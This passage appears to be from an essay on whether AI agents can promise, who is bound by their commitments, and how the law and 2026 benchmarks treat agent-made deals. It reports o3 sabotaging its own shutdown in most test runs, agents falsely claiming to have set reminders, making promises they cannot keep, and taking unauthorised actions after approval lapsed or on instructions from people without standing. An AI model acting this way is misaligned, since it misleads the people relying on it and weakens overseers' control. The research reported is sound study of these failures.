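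The objection is more convincing for promises than for assertions. A parent can treat a toddler's report as weak evidence. But the retailer needs to know whether it is entitled to 1,000 descriptions, and a proto-promise would leave that unsettled.

Others want to change the concepts. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, predict that theories of assertion will turn out to be too centred on humans and that a more abstract notion will fit machine learning systems, but they don't develop that notion. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further. They start from everyday observations by users, such as that ChatGPT understands a question and answers it. They argue that anything that does this must have a network of related states, including beliefs, desires and intentions, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. To people who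 call it "just autocomplete", they reply that a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but not *just* that. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views build in assumptions about humans.

A sceptic will not accept the opening observation, because whether ChatGPT understands the question is the point in dispute. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about S's mind, premise 4 still needs an answer, because an agent with beliefs and intentions may have nothing to lose and no money to refund.

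### Four accounts of why promises bind

Theories of promising also have to explain where the obligation to keep a promise comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts them into four families by how they explain it.

In normative power theories, people bind themselves directly, by using a power to create obligations at will. Raz thinks that people have this power because it is valuable to them, since it gives them more control over their lives and lets them cooperate. David Owens thinks it is valuable because people want authority over what others do. If neither S nor B has interests, the power would benefit neither of them, so S probably lacks it. However, Raz thinks that institutions can have normative powers too, for somewhat different reasons. The translation company could therefore have the power and use it through S.

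According to convention theories, a promise depends on a shared practice, just as a home run depends on the rules of baseball. If the practice of promising came to include AI agents, S's words could be a promise whatever went on inside S. Why anyone should keep that promise is a separate question. John Rawls argued that people must follow the rules of a just institution if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. The company has accepted the benefits of trading, but S has gained nothing that it could be said to accept. So on this view, two agents could easily exchange promises, but their principals would have the duty to keep them.

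Expectation theories base the obligation on what the promise leads the promisee to expect. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the speaker deliberately leads the hearer to expect an act, knows that the hearer wants to be sure of it, and tries to provide that assurance. Both know what the other is doing. The speaker must then do the act unless the hearer consents to its not being done or there is a special justification. Judith Thomson describes a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker, and thinks that breaking it wrongs the promisee only if the promisee suffers some loss.

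What this implies for two agents depends on which promisee we consider. B can rely on S in the sense that it stops looking for other suppliers. A thermostat relies on its sensor in much the same sense, but a faulty sensor doesn't wrong the thermostat. Scanlon defends his principle by appealing to people's strong reasons for wanting not to be deceived, and B has no such reasons if nothing is good or bad for it.

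The retailer, by contrast, can lose money. If it booked advertising for Saturday because B's records showed a delivery on Friday, Thomson's theory can explain why it has a complaint. Scanlon's conditions are harder to meet, because the retailer's staff may not know that S exists. If B had filed the message away and nobody had made plans, the retailer would not have relied on it, so whether a broken promise wronged the retailer would depend on what B did with the message.

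Critics also call expectation theories circular. The obligation is supposed to come from the promisee's trust, but the promisee trusts the promisor because of the obligation. B could avoid this circularity by basing its expectation on S's delivery record. But the retailer could form the same expectation about a reliable script that had promised nothing, so defenders of these theories would still have to explain what the promise added.

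Margaret Gilbert's theory is the hardest for agents to satisfy. She thinks a promise is a joint commitment, in which two parties commit themselves together to a plan for one of them to act. Each must openly express readiness to commit, and both expressions must be common knowledge. An offer and an acceptance look like such expressions, but S and B may have no readiness to express, and agents on an unreliable network generally can't reach common knowledge. The two companies may not meet these conditions either, because on Monday each may be unaware of the other. They are jointly committed only if what their agents know counts as their own knowledge.

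### Who answers for the words

Most philosophers who doubt that a chatbot can be responsible for what it says look for a person to hold responsible instead. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for what she says. Green and Michel similarly describe the output of such machines as "proxy speech acts".

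In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that if someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa, Amazon owes her the chocolate. He thinks conversation is different. He imagines a later Alexa that learns from its owner, "promises" to buy a new product when it comes out, and doesn't. Amazon inspects the device and finds that it works as designed. The owner seems to have a complaint, yet neither Amazon nor its engineers made the promise. According to Löhr, either people must widen the idea of responsibility so that the chatbot itself can bear it, or the chatbot never promised anything and they have no language for what it did. He prefers to widen the idea.

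The second option may be less drastic than he suggests. Fintan Mallory argues that people treat chatbots as characters in a game of make-believe, which would explain how they can talk about a chatbot's promises without believing it has made any. Williams and Bayne object that this view treats an advanced chatbot as if it were on the same level as a calculator. But their objection is about the chatbot's abilities, and a very capable system could still have made no promises.

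Löhr's example also differs from the translation sale, where S is clearly the company's proxy because the company sent it to win orders. A harder problem, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, is that a proxy who chooses her own words needs the same mental capacities as any other speaker, and S chose the price and the date. But the company can avoid this problem by announcing that it will honour whatever S offers. It could make the same announcement about prices it picked by rolling dice, even though dice have no intentions.

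### A silent performer and an eloquent defaulter

Suppose one supplier agent delivers every order on time but gives a nonsensical answer when B asks why it should. Another explains perfectly why suppliers should keep their promises and apologises for each failure, but never delivers anything.

To a sceptic, an agent that delivers reliably but can't explain itself is only a reliable machine. It also does badly on Brandom's account, because it can't defend its claims when challenged. Fleig-Goldstein's criterion doesn't require an explanation, so he would want to see how the agent copes when its resources shrink. Like some conscientious people, it might turn out to be committed to delivering without being able to say so.

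The second agent would impress anyone who judged it by conversation alone. Cappelen and Dever warn that poor performance doesn't show that a system has no mind, and an unreliable person can still promise. But an agent that has ample resources, accepts every criticism and never improves fails Fleig-Goldstein's test. His scheme then classes it as an incompetent system, which is not accountable for its violations. This excuses only the agent, not the company that keeps using it to take orders.

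The same agent is a problem for expectation theories, because after enough failures nobody will expect it to deliver. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that no one believes the next one. Either that promise doesn't bind him, which is hard to accept, or something other than expectation binds him.

### Commitments without promises

If the sceptic is right, S has never promised B anything. The marketplace can still have a rule that an accepted offer counts as a commitment by the supplier agent that sent it. A chess program can put its opponent in check without intending anything, because the rules of chess determine which positions are check. In the same way, the marketplace's rules can make S the debtor of a commitment, allow B to release S from it, and count a missed deadline as a violation. These rules are enough for Singh's notation to apply, since it doesn't represent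 the sender's mental state.

Commitments of this kind lack much of what people value in a promise. If S violates one, it has not betrayed B, and an apology from S would only be a message. The rules also give S no reason of its own to comply, just as the rules of chess require a player to get out of check but give nobody a reason to play. The reasons have to come from S's training and instructions, or from companies that want to keep trading there.

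They do explain what S could owe B if both belonged to the retailer. There would then be no legal obligation and perhaps no promise, but S would owe B the translations under the retailer's own rules for its software. The retailer could cancel that obligation at any time by changing the rules.

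## Who is bound: the model, the running instance or the principal

A marketplace rule that makes S the debtor must specify what "S" refers to. When S writes "I will deliver by Friday", "I" could refer to at least five things. The first is the model's weights, the many billions of numbers that training produced and that every copy of the model shares. The second is a running instance, one session in which those weights process the exchange with B. The third is that session together with its memory and tools, which Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call an agent instance and compare to a program running on a computer. The fourth is S's account on the marketplace, which may have a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. The fifth is S's principal, the translation company behind the account.

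### Five candidates for the debtor

The debtor, whatever it is, should still exist when the commitment comes due, and nobody on its side should be able to end the commitment by restarting a program or deleting a file. The table applies this standard to five situations that are common for software but almost never arise for people.

| Situation | Weights | Running instance | Instance with memory and tools | Account or key | Principal |
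|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session ends on Wednesday | Debtor remains | Debtor gone | Remains if a new session loads the memory | Remains | Remains |
| The company copies S, and both copies could deliver | One debtor | The original, if anyone can tell which it is | Two equally good candidates | One debtor, if the copies share the account | One debtor |
| A new version replaces the model | Remains in storage at best | Debtor gone | Unclear | Remains | Remains |
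| Someone wipes S's memory | Remains | Remains until the session ends | Arguably gone | Remains | Remains |
| S and B run on the same model | Debtor and creditor are the same | Two parties | Two parties | Two parties | Two parties |

The weights are most clearly the wrong party to treat as bound when S and B run on the same model. In Anthropic's office market, Claude agents bought second-hand goods from one another, and if the weights had been the party to each deal, Claude would have owed the goods to itself. The same weights also serve thousands of unrelated customers, and it would be odd if a copy answering a hospital's phones owed B product descriptions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models. That would keep the debtor in existence, but the weights can't translate the descriptions while they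 are in storage.

The best reason for binding the running instance is that it wrote the message. But an instance may last only seconds, and Arbel and colleagues point out that even one conversation can move between chips in several data centres. If the session were the debtor, the translation company could wipe out S's debts by closing it.

With its memory and tools attached, S looks more like a lasting agent. Arbel and colleagues compare this way of identifying agents to John Locke's view of persons, on which mental states belong to one thinker if they interact in the right way. The comparison is less helpful for debts, because a woman who forgets that she borrowed $200 still owes it, whereas S with an empty memory would arguably be a new agent that owes nothing. Gradual changes also make S hard to identify. The company might update the model in March and rewrite its instructions in April.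 As with the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all eventually replaced, nobody could say when the old S had ended, and the retailer shouldn't have to work it out.

Copying causes a more practical problem. Suppose the company copies S on Tuesday to process orders faster. Both copies have a record of the promise, so each may leave the work to the other, or both may deliver and send a bill. If the debtor is the account that both copies use, there is one commitment. The first full delivery discharges it, the retailer pays $200 once, and if neither copy delivers there is one violation. Arbel and colleagues give the example of the workplace chat program Slack, which checks Clara's login credentials but not whether she is psychologically continuous with yesterday's Clara.

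An account's key can be stolen, its owner can close it, and it holds no money unless someone deposits it. It is therefore better suited to naming the debtor than to being the debtor. Of the five candidates, only the principal works as the debtor in every case without conditions. Companies can disappear too, but insolvency law then gives their creditors a claim on whatever is left. In the formula C(S, B, true, deliver), S is therefore best read as the name of an account through which the translation company owes the work. If S and B both belong to the retailer, the account still shows which program has to do the work.

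### Contracts made by tools

The law mostly gives the same answer. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, long before today's language models, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, as it stood in March 2026, is a typical enactment. It allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. It also covers a person dealing with an electronic agent, and it leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law.

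The Act's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool. A contract normally requires intention, and they found it in how people program and use the machine. But they foresaw software that could learn from experience and write its own instructions, and suggested that courts might interpret the term "electronic agent" to take account of such software.

UNCITRAL adopted its model law in 2024 with such software in mind. The text expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. The guide to the law lists factors a court might consider when deciding who "uses" S and so counts as the source of its messages: who deployed the system, who controls its settings, who benefits, what sort of contract it is, and what is customary in the trade. These factors help when several firms are involved with an agent. In the sale to B, they point to the translation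 company, which deployed S, set its price range and collects the $200. The company can count as the source of the message to B without having known about it. If the marketplace ran S and chose its prices, and the translation company only did the translating, the factors would point to different firms.

### Where a tool differs from an employee

Lawyers also have the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American summary, under which an agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. If an AI agent such as S has no will of its own, it can't consent, so it isn't an agent in this strict legal sense.

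The difference matters when S goes beyond its instructions. Suppose the company has told S never to promise compensation above $50, and S promises B $500. A human salesman who did this would have exceeded his authority, and the company could refuse to pay unless it had led the retailer to believe he had that authority. If S is a tool, it has no authority to exceed, and under UNCITRAL's rule the promise is the company's, whether or not anyone expected it. So treating S as a tool can give the retailer a stronger claim than treating it as a member of staff, at least if the retailer had no reason to suspect a mistake.

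Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to identify what can go wrong between an AI agent and its own principal. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't say which platforms are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to others. With a human agent, a principal can design incentives, monitor the work and go to court. Kolt doubts these remedies will work for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret, and he argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability. These problems don't weaken the retailer's claim, so the translation company may have to answer for promises it had no practical way of preventing.

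### Whose knowledge counts

Contract law sometimes depends on what a party knew, which is hard to apply when a tool that supposedly knows nothing made the contract. The best-known case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. A fault in Quoine's software led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed them. The court held that reversing the trades breached Quoine's contract with B2C2, even though the fault had given B2C2 a windfall (RPC, *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, 2021).

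Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one party was mistaken and the other knew it. Nobody at B2C2 was making decisions when the trades went through, so the majority asked whether B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the majority considered his state of mind from the programming until the contract was formed, whereas the lower court had considered it only when he wrote the software. A contract can therefore fail if the programmer discovers a fault later and keeps the program running to exploit it. B2C2's programmer did not have the required knowledge, so the trades stood.

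This reasoning suits the software in the case. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that a deterministic algorithm always gives the same output for the same input and can't develop its own responses to new conditions. Whoever wrote such a program is well placed to know what it will offer. Kingsley Napley, a law firm commenting on the earlier ruling, expected the reasoning to be harder to apply where a team of programmers had written the software. It is harder still to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that fixes what S will charge. The people who trained the model had never heard of the retailer, and the engineer who set S up may have told it only to win profitable orders. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises this problem of whose mental state is relevant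 when no human takes part in forming the contract.

Suppose again that S drops two zeros and offers the whole job for $2. B's model might write in its working notes that the price must be an error, then accept quickly. If nobody at the retailer reads those notes, a court that asks only what B's programmer knew or foresaw could find no knowledge of the mistake and hold the translation company to the price. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, would instead have asked whether a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would find it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. A price of $2 for 1,000 translations would surely meet that test.

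Mance's test seems better suited to language-model agents, since it doesn't require a court to find a mind that held the knowledge. It does create some uncertainty for traders, because a completed deal might be reopened if the price looked strange. UNCITRAL's optional article on unexpected actions is similar in that it refers to what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. Its drafters also considered a general rule that would infer a party's state of mind from how that party designed and operated its system, but left the matter to judges.

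Companies can settle some of this in advance by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. Their version of 28 May 2026 was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. In 2025, the institute adopted model rules for digital assistants that make contracts on behalf of consumers.

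### Finding someone who can answer

A rule that the principal owes the work is of little use to a retailer that can't find the principal. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which authenticates a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and links it to an agent or the agent's actions. A licence plate does something similar for cars. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it when somebody has a claim, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. An agent might also be bound to several parties, including the employee who uses it, the employer and an insurer.

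In their scheme, an agent ID instead identifies a particular agent instance. With an ID, B could tell on Thursday that it was still dealing with the instance that made Monday's offer, and could trace a helper program back to the agent that created it. But an ID could be just a unique number, which isn't enough for the retailer to know where to send a demand for $200.

Existing logins can link some of an agent's actions to its principal. A bank has to know who its customers are, so it can trace what an agent does in a customer's account to that customer. Many other services have only a pseudonym for each user. Chan and colleagues found no comparable authentication system for dealings between agents.

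For the retailer to get its money back, the identity binding has to attach to the offer itself, for instance through a signature that anyone can still check after the session ends. The binding should lead to the translation company rather than to an engineer whose login S used, and it should include evidence that S was acting for the company. If an intermediary holds the company's name, it must be willing to disclose it for a $200 dispute and not just for a police inquiry. Even then, the company may have no money, or it may be in a country where suing it costs more than the debt. Identity binding can't fix these problems, though it could let B discover them before paying in advance.

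Binding also poses risks to the people it identifies. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger personal safety and discourage whistleblowers, and that a security failure could expose users' details. They don't recommend binding for every use of agents. The case for it is fairly strong when a supplier takes money and promises work in return.

### Could S owe anything itself?

Some philosophers and lawyers think that the principal should not always be the only debtor. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) starts with corporations and argues that a firm such as Microsoft can itself intend to increase its profits, beyond what its managers intend. Social scientists can't explain what firms do without attributing goals to them, and List thinks that if an explanation needs something, there is a provisional reason to accept that it is real. In his account,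 an intentional agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. A firm can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not form an agent. List thinks that AI systems can meet them too, and that under certain conditions they might, like corporations, bear responsibility and have limited rights and legal personhood.

List doesn't think that having goals is enough to make a system responsible. It would have to be a moral agent, which is a more demanding standard. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to meet that standard, or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else, or both. The analogy between corporations and AI agents is also weaker than it looks, because a corporation has directors and employees who can recognise a duty on its behalf. If an AI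 agent owed something separately from its principal, there might be nobody inside the agent to recognise that duty.

Arbel and colleagues make a more practical argument, which doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or moral. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing only Wal-Mart would not deter the employee, who knows his own plans far better than any manager. Similarly, the people who deploy AI agents often can't predict or monitor them, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to give the agents themselves a reason to behave.

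A sanction also has to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. Punishing one twin also won't work if each is content as long as either of them prospers. Two copies of an AI system could be like either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy, which suggests to Arbel and colleagues that some models care about their copies. But the models may only have been reacting to dramatic wording.

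Their solution, an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, avoids having to count agents. It would be a company with publicly identified human owners and AI managers, and it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its legal personhood would be a limited set of powers and liabilities, which lawmakers could grant without deciding whether the AI has any moral claims. A managing agent would hold the company's key and could issue restricted permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Whatever an agent did with those credentials would be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not object that the agent had exceeded its role. If S operated through an A-corp, the A-corp would owe B the descriptions, whichever model or copy was running on Friday.

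Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop coherent goals over time. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the managers of an A-corp would have reason to share control only with agents whose goals match their own, and badly run A-corps would go broke. A penalty would then threaten something the managers need. This is plausible for an agent that plans over months, but less so for a session that will end on Friday and whose instructions cover only this order.

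The case against personhood is mostly about money. S has no assets, so a judgment against S alone would be worthless. An A-corp could have assets, but its owner might put in $50 and withdraw the profits every week. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested. They answer that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners who order wrongdoing remain liable for it. These protections matter in a large case, but few retailers would go to court to make an owner pay $200.

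Duplication makes this worse, because an owner could start a new A-corp for every risky order. Arbel and colleagues think registration costs and capital requirements would discourage this, but costs high enough to do so would also deter honest suppliers who sell small jobs. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime. Jack Balkin holds that the law should decide only how to divide rights and duties among human beings.

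LoPucki and Balkin have the stronger argument in the case of the translation sale. The retailer already has a claim against a whole company, and moving the debt to an A-corp with $50 would leave the retailer worse off unless the company also remained liable. The A-corp proposal is more attractive when B would otherwise know its counterparty only by an anonymous key, because an A-corp would at least have a named owner and an account from which a court could order payment.

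## Whether agents keep track of what they owe and to whom

A claim against the translation company is of some use to the retailer, but the retailer would rather have its descriptions on Friday. That depends on S, which can fail even when it has no incentive to cheat. S might promise work it has no means of doing, forget the job by Thursday, or drop it because someone with no right to cancel told it to stop. In 2026 several research groups tested for such failures, mostly in settings where the agent had nothing to gain from them.

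### Promising what the software cannot do

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" usually doesn't run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* uses its title phrase for promises like this, which nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can carry out. The fault exists as soon as the agent makes the promise, so an operator can find it before deployment by comparing what the agent says it will do with what it can do.

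The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as asking the model to send a reminder or to remember an allergy for next time. They varied what the model could do. In one setup it had no tools. In another it had a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets it act later. Three more setups each added one ability to those tools: scheduling, memory between conversations, or passing a case to human staff.

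Four fairly small models, given no tools and no information about when they would run, made an empty commitment in 37.2% of their replies. In another 8.7%, they claimed to have already done something they had not done, such as setting a reminder. The combined failure rate was 45.9%, compared with 14.8% when the models had a scheduler, 28.8% when they had memory and 23.7% when they had human staff to call on. Even with a scheduler, the models sometimes promised a reminder and never set it.

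OpenAI's much stronger gpt-6.1-sol failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, mostly because it said it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also judged all the replies, including its own, and flagged too many. But even excluding every false alarm, the small models failed in at least 31.5% of replies.

S resembles a customer-service agent more than a general assistant, and the researchers also tested that role. Models playing a utility company's support agent failed less often, in 30.6% of replies without tools. But in 27.3% of the promises they made, they said a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. An agent that speaks for a company seems quick to make promises on behalf of the company's staff.

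The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Stating the facts.** A short paragraph about when the model runs and what it remembers cut failures without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%. With a scheduler it made no difference.
- **Giving an instruction.** Telling the model to call the right tool immediately or admit that it can't help cut failures without tools by 40.6 percentage points. With a scheduler, however, models declined more requests that they could have met, an increase of 8.8 points.
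- **Checking each reply.** A second model looked for unsupported promises, and the first model rewrote the replies it flagged. This cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 with a scheduler, where wrongful refusals rose by only 0.8 points.

Checking replies worked best, but a rewritten reply only states that no reminder exists. The check is also fairly shallow, because it tests whether the model called a suitable tool, not whether the call matched the promise. S could call its translation software and pass the check even if it had promised 1,000 descriptions by Friday and could finish only 600. To catch that, the company would have to compare each new promise with S's remaining capacity.

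### Remembering at the right moment

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to do something when the time comes. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this by taking eight models through a simulated week. At each of 80 steps, the agent had to do an everyday activity and decide whether any of its outstanding tasks was due. Some tasks carried over from earlier days, and others changed after the agent had accepted them. Liu and Gabriel tried eight ways of organising the agent, and none averaged more than 50% on either kind of task. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.4, so newer models may do better.

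Agents can also remember a fact but fail to raise it when it matters. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted a fact early in a conversation and later mentioned something that should have prompted a warning, such as a user leaving a taxi with a cello still in the boot. When asked directly, leading models recalled about 98% of such facts in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but they became less likely to raise them unprompted as the conversation grew. Unnecessary warnings were also common. When the user had already dealt with the problem, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting correctly kept quiet in only 44% of cases.

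A supplier with that habit might deliver an order the customer had cancelled. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both mistakes by storing a pending task separately from the decision about whether to act on it now. The system removes a one-off task once the agent has acted on it, and any task that the user withdraws. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Liu and Gabriel's test from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means no missed or mistimed actions.

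### Who may cancel

A withdrawal should count only if it comes from someone entitled to make it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, using a simulated workplace chat. Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room called Maple once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. Later somebody tries to cancel. After either one or twenty steps of unrelated chat, a program announces that the agenda is final, and the researchers check whether the assistant books the room.

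Only someone with standing, meaning the right to release this particular commitment, can cancel it. Alice has standing because she is the creditor. So does a colleague she has named to decide for her, or anyone the workplace policy authorises. Her manager does not have standing just by outranking her. If Bob reports that Alice no longer needs the room, the assistant should confirm this with Alice. If he says the room is closed on Friday, it should check whether that is true. If Alice cancels and Bob then says to go ahead, the commitment stays cancelled.

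The researchers wrote 1,440 episodes covering eight kinds of task and ran them with six models. They used two kinds of task to tune the experiment and reported results for the other 1,080 episodes. In half of the episodes, the assistant had a written policy explaining who could cancel. The table gives results, in percent, for the half without one.

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody cancelled | Acted after the creditor's own direct cancellation | Dropped it without asking, after a message from someone without standing | Acted when a colleague revived a cancelled request |
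|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 69 | 18 | 94 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 39 | 19 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 39 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 0 | 64 | 72 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 | 8 | 58 | 72 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 8 |

Qwen3.5-9B typically told Alice that it understood and wouldn't book the room, then booked it a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague of equal rank told it directly not to bother. gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83% of runs, but its average in the table is much lower because it usually asked Alice when a colleague only hinted that the room wasn't needed, or when a bot posted the cancellation.

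Some of these failures have nothing to do with cancellation. Llama dropped most promises whoever spoke, mainly because it forgot them. When nobody cancelled, gpt-6.1-sol dropped 17% of its promises, all in one badly designed task that required the assistant to post an announcement without being given the text. The 69% and 83% figures rest on only 36 runs each, but 83% is still far above that 17%. Alice's cancellation did have some effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which carried out 92% of its promises when nobody cancelled.

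### Knowing the rule and knowing the current state

The written policy helped the larger models a great deal. Under this policy, only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel, and the assistant should check with the requester if anyone else tries. With the policy, gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B mostly asked Alice instead of obeying Bob. But Qwen3.5-9B still acted after Alice's own cancellation in 75% of runs.

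These errors need different information to fix. A model that obeys Bob has kept track of the open promise and of who spoke, but it wrongly treats Bob's word as enough to end the promise. Better memory would not correct this, because the model needs to be told who may cancel. A model that books the room after Alice cancels has accepted the right person's instruction and then lost track of it, so it needs a reminder that she cancelled. Telling it who may cancel would not supply that.

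Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the models accurate information a piece at a time, without the policy. A single sentence stating the rule cut Qwen3.8-27B's wrongful drops from 64% to 37%. A note after every message naming Alice as the creditor cut them to about 10%. But the same note made Gemma more likely to carry out promises that Alice or her delegate had released, from 53% of runs to 74%, because the note still described the commitment as open. When the researchers added a line recording the release, Gemma's figure fell to 32%, but Llama still didn't improve.

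Letting a model reason before answering had mixed effects. With reasoning, Gemma carried out promises it had been released from in 9% of runs, down from 53%, but without the policy it dropped more promises when people with no standing to release it said it could. Like greater size, reasoning seems to help a model follow what has happened, but not recognize who can release it from a promise.

Stronger models can also miss that their permission to act has ended if nobody tells them. In Santos-Grueiro (2026), *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the instructions allowed an agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through the task, the approval lapsed or the conditions changed. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a timely notice, the numbers fell to one and zero.

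Giving the agents a tool for checking the current status worked less consistently across models. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and made only two unauthorised changes. Sonnet used it in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes. So if B cancels on Wednesday, it should send S a message and not just update a page that S could look up.

### A ledger the agent keeps itself

A working agent has no researcher to tell it what it owes, so Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger, a list of commitments that the model updates itself and sees again after every message. They left out gpt-6.1-sol because it never acted on a released promise. Each entry in the ledger names the creditor and the promise, and marks the promise as open, released, done or on hold. The researchers told the models to record every promise and every change, but not who was entitled to make a change.

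After a release by Alice or her delegate, Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 67% of runs without the ledger and 6% with it. But when someone without the authority to release the models from a promise told them to drop it, they often recorded it as released, in 42% of runs for gpt-6-luna and up to 85% for Llama. The models had been told to record changes but not how to decide whose messages counted as changes, so they recorded Bob's "don't book it" just as they would have recorded Alice's. They then saw "released" after every message. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma wrongly dropped far more promises with the ledger than without it.

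Adding the policy gave the models a way to decide what belonged in the ledger. The results below are percentages. "Strict accuracy" is the share of runs in which the model did the right thing, including telling Alice when her delegate had cancelled.

| Model | False releases recorded, ledger only | False releases recorded, ledger and policy | Strict accuracy, policy only | Strict accuracy, ledger only | Strict accuracy, both |
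|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 46 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77 | 1 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84 | 14 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 68 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| gpt-6-luna | 42 | 0 | 49 | 43 | 83 |

Every model did best with the combination, but only gpt-6-luna's improvement over the policy alone, from 49% to 83%, is clearly larger than chance could explain. The two small models at the bottom of the range, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama, still recorded many false releases when given the policy.

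*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports much the same problem with permissions. One model summarised a company's changing permissions in a memory, and another acted on that memory without seeing the original messages. In the worst results, the memory wrongly showed 45.4% of unauthorised requests as permitted. The second model acted on such errors in 99% of trials. When the researchers substituted a correct memory, it acted on an unauthorised request in one trial out of 390.

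The first model had often mistaken a colleague's remark about an old permission for a new grant. An instruction to record only what an authorised approver had granted cut unauthorised actions in purchasing from 26.6% to 8.5%, but raised them in cybersecurity tasks from 10.5% to 20.4%. The main problem in the cybersecurity tasks was that genuine changes, including withdrawals of permission, never reached the memory, and with the instruction the model produced more updates that the software couldn't read. An operator who adds such an instruction should therefore also check that updates are being saved. Even a saved withdrawal may have no effect. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* and found that none enforced revocation in every case.

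### When the creditor is another agent

The creditors in Wei and colleagues' study were people on the same team as the assistant, but much of the debtor's task would be the same if the creditor were B. S would still have to remember its promise through days of other messages, notice a release, and ignore cancellations from agents without standing. If the retailer's catalogue agent told S that the descriptions were no longer needed, that agent would be in Bob's position, and S should check with B.

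It is less clear how S would treat a release from B. The models were generally more willing to drop a promise when a person told them to than when a bot did, and no episode included a bot with the right to release them. The caution that protects S from stray messages might also make it slow to accept a valid release from B. Alice also answered the assistant's first message, and always truthfully, whereas B might have lost its record of Wednesday's cancellation and tell S on Thursday to carry on.

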